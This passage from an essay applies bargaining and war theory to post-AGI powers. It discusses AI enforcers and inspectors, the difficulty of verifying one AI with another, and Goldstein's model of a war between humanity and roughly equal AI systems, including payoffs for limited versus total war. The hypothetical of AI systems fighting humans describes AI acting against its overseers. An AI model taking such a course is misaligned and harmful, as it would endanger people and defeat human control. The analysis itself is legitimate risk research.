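Reliable enforcement could also help with private stakes by letting powers commit before they know what they have at stake. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed that an efficient procedure needs no subsidy if nobody can withdraw after learning their own preferences. If stakes range from 0 to 10 and the two sides are treated equally, each power would gain about 0.8 systems on average by signing early. But an A that then learned it would gain 10 from the initiative, or a B that learned it would lose nothing, would expect to lose about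 0.8 from the agreement and would want to leave. A power still working out its values might sign such an agreement, and an AI enforcer could keep it from withdrawing later.

### Hidden weapons and untrustworthy inspectors

Forethought is somewhat hopeful about enforcement, but concedes that a power might secretly build what it needs for a decisive lead. Inspection need not be perfect to deter this. Suppose each power holds 5,000 units of resources under an agreement. A secret programme would give a power 10,000 if it succeeded and leave it with 1 if its rival found out. A power that values every unit equally, such as one that wants as many galaxies as possible, will be deterred only if the chance of discovery is above 50%. For a power with logarithmic values, which cares mainly about not losing everything, about 8% is enough.

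AI inspectors might be able to confirm that a rival was keeping its word without revealing the rival's military secrets. But each power would have to trust the inspector, and Forethought notes that one side may be unable to tell whether the other's self-binding system works as its owner claims. A second AI system could check the first, but it would need checking too. Because developers train AI systems rather than write their behaviour line by line, they often have little insight into how a system will pursue its goals. Goldstein adds that such systems can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, and the first serious violation of a treaty between post-AGI powers would be unfamiliar.

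Better information may also show that a deal is hopeless. Powell points out that in 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it grew more certain about Hitler's aims, because it concluded that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. An inspector that could read a rival's goals might likewise find that no acceptable deal exists.

Technology that lets powers make binding commitments could also make their threats more credible. An AI system that will certainly punish a broken treaty differs little from one that will certainly carry out a threat. Automatic retaliation is also dangerous because a sensor's false alarm could trigger it. A joint enforcer could forbid threats, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that every power would agree to this, presumably because some would expect to gain from extortion.

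Goldstein tests the bargaining model on a conflict between humanity and AI systems of roughly equal power. Much of what helps states agree would be missing. The two sides would have no earlier wars to learn from, and nobody knows how to convert a score on an AI benchmark into a chance of victory. They might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence, so sharing it might not bring their estimates closer together.

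They could also find it hard to limit a war once it had started. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. Fearon thinks that a small number of states could easily solve this kind of problem by talking. That seems right before a war, when the two sides could agree on limits, but less so once fighting has disrupted communication.

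Goldstein's remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and giving AI systems property rights or a territory of their own so that they have more to lose from war. He does not apply the model to AI systems that are vastly stronger than humans, because such systems would lose almost nothing by fighting.

Enforcement might also arrive too late. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state develops superintelligence. Under Powell's condition, a very patient power would strike first if its rival's chance of victory were about to rise from 50% to 99%, unless war would destroy about a third of everything at stake. Higher stakes give both sides more reason to negotiate, but they do not make an unenforceable promise believable. A slower race would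 give the powers more time to build and test an enforcer.
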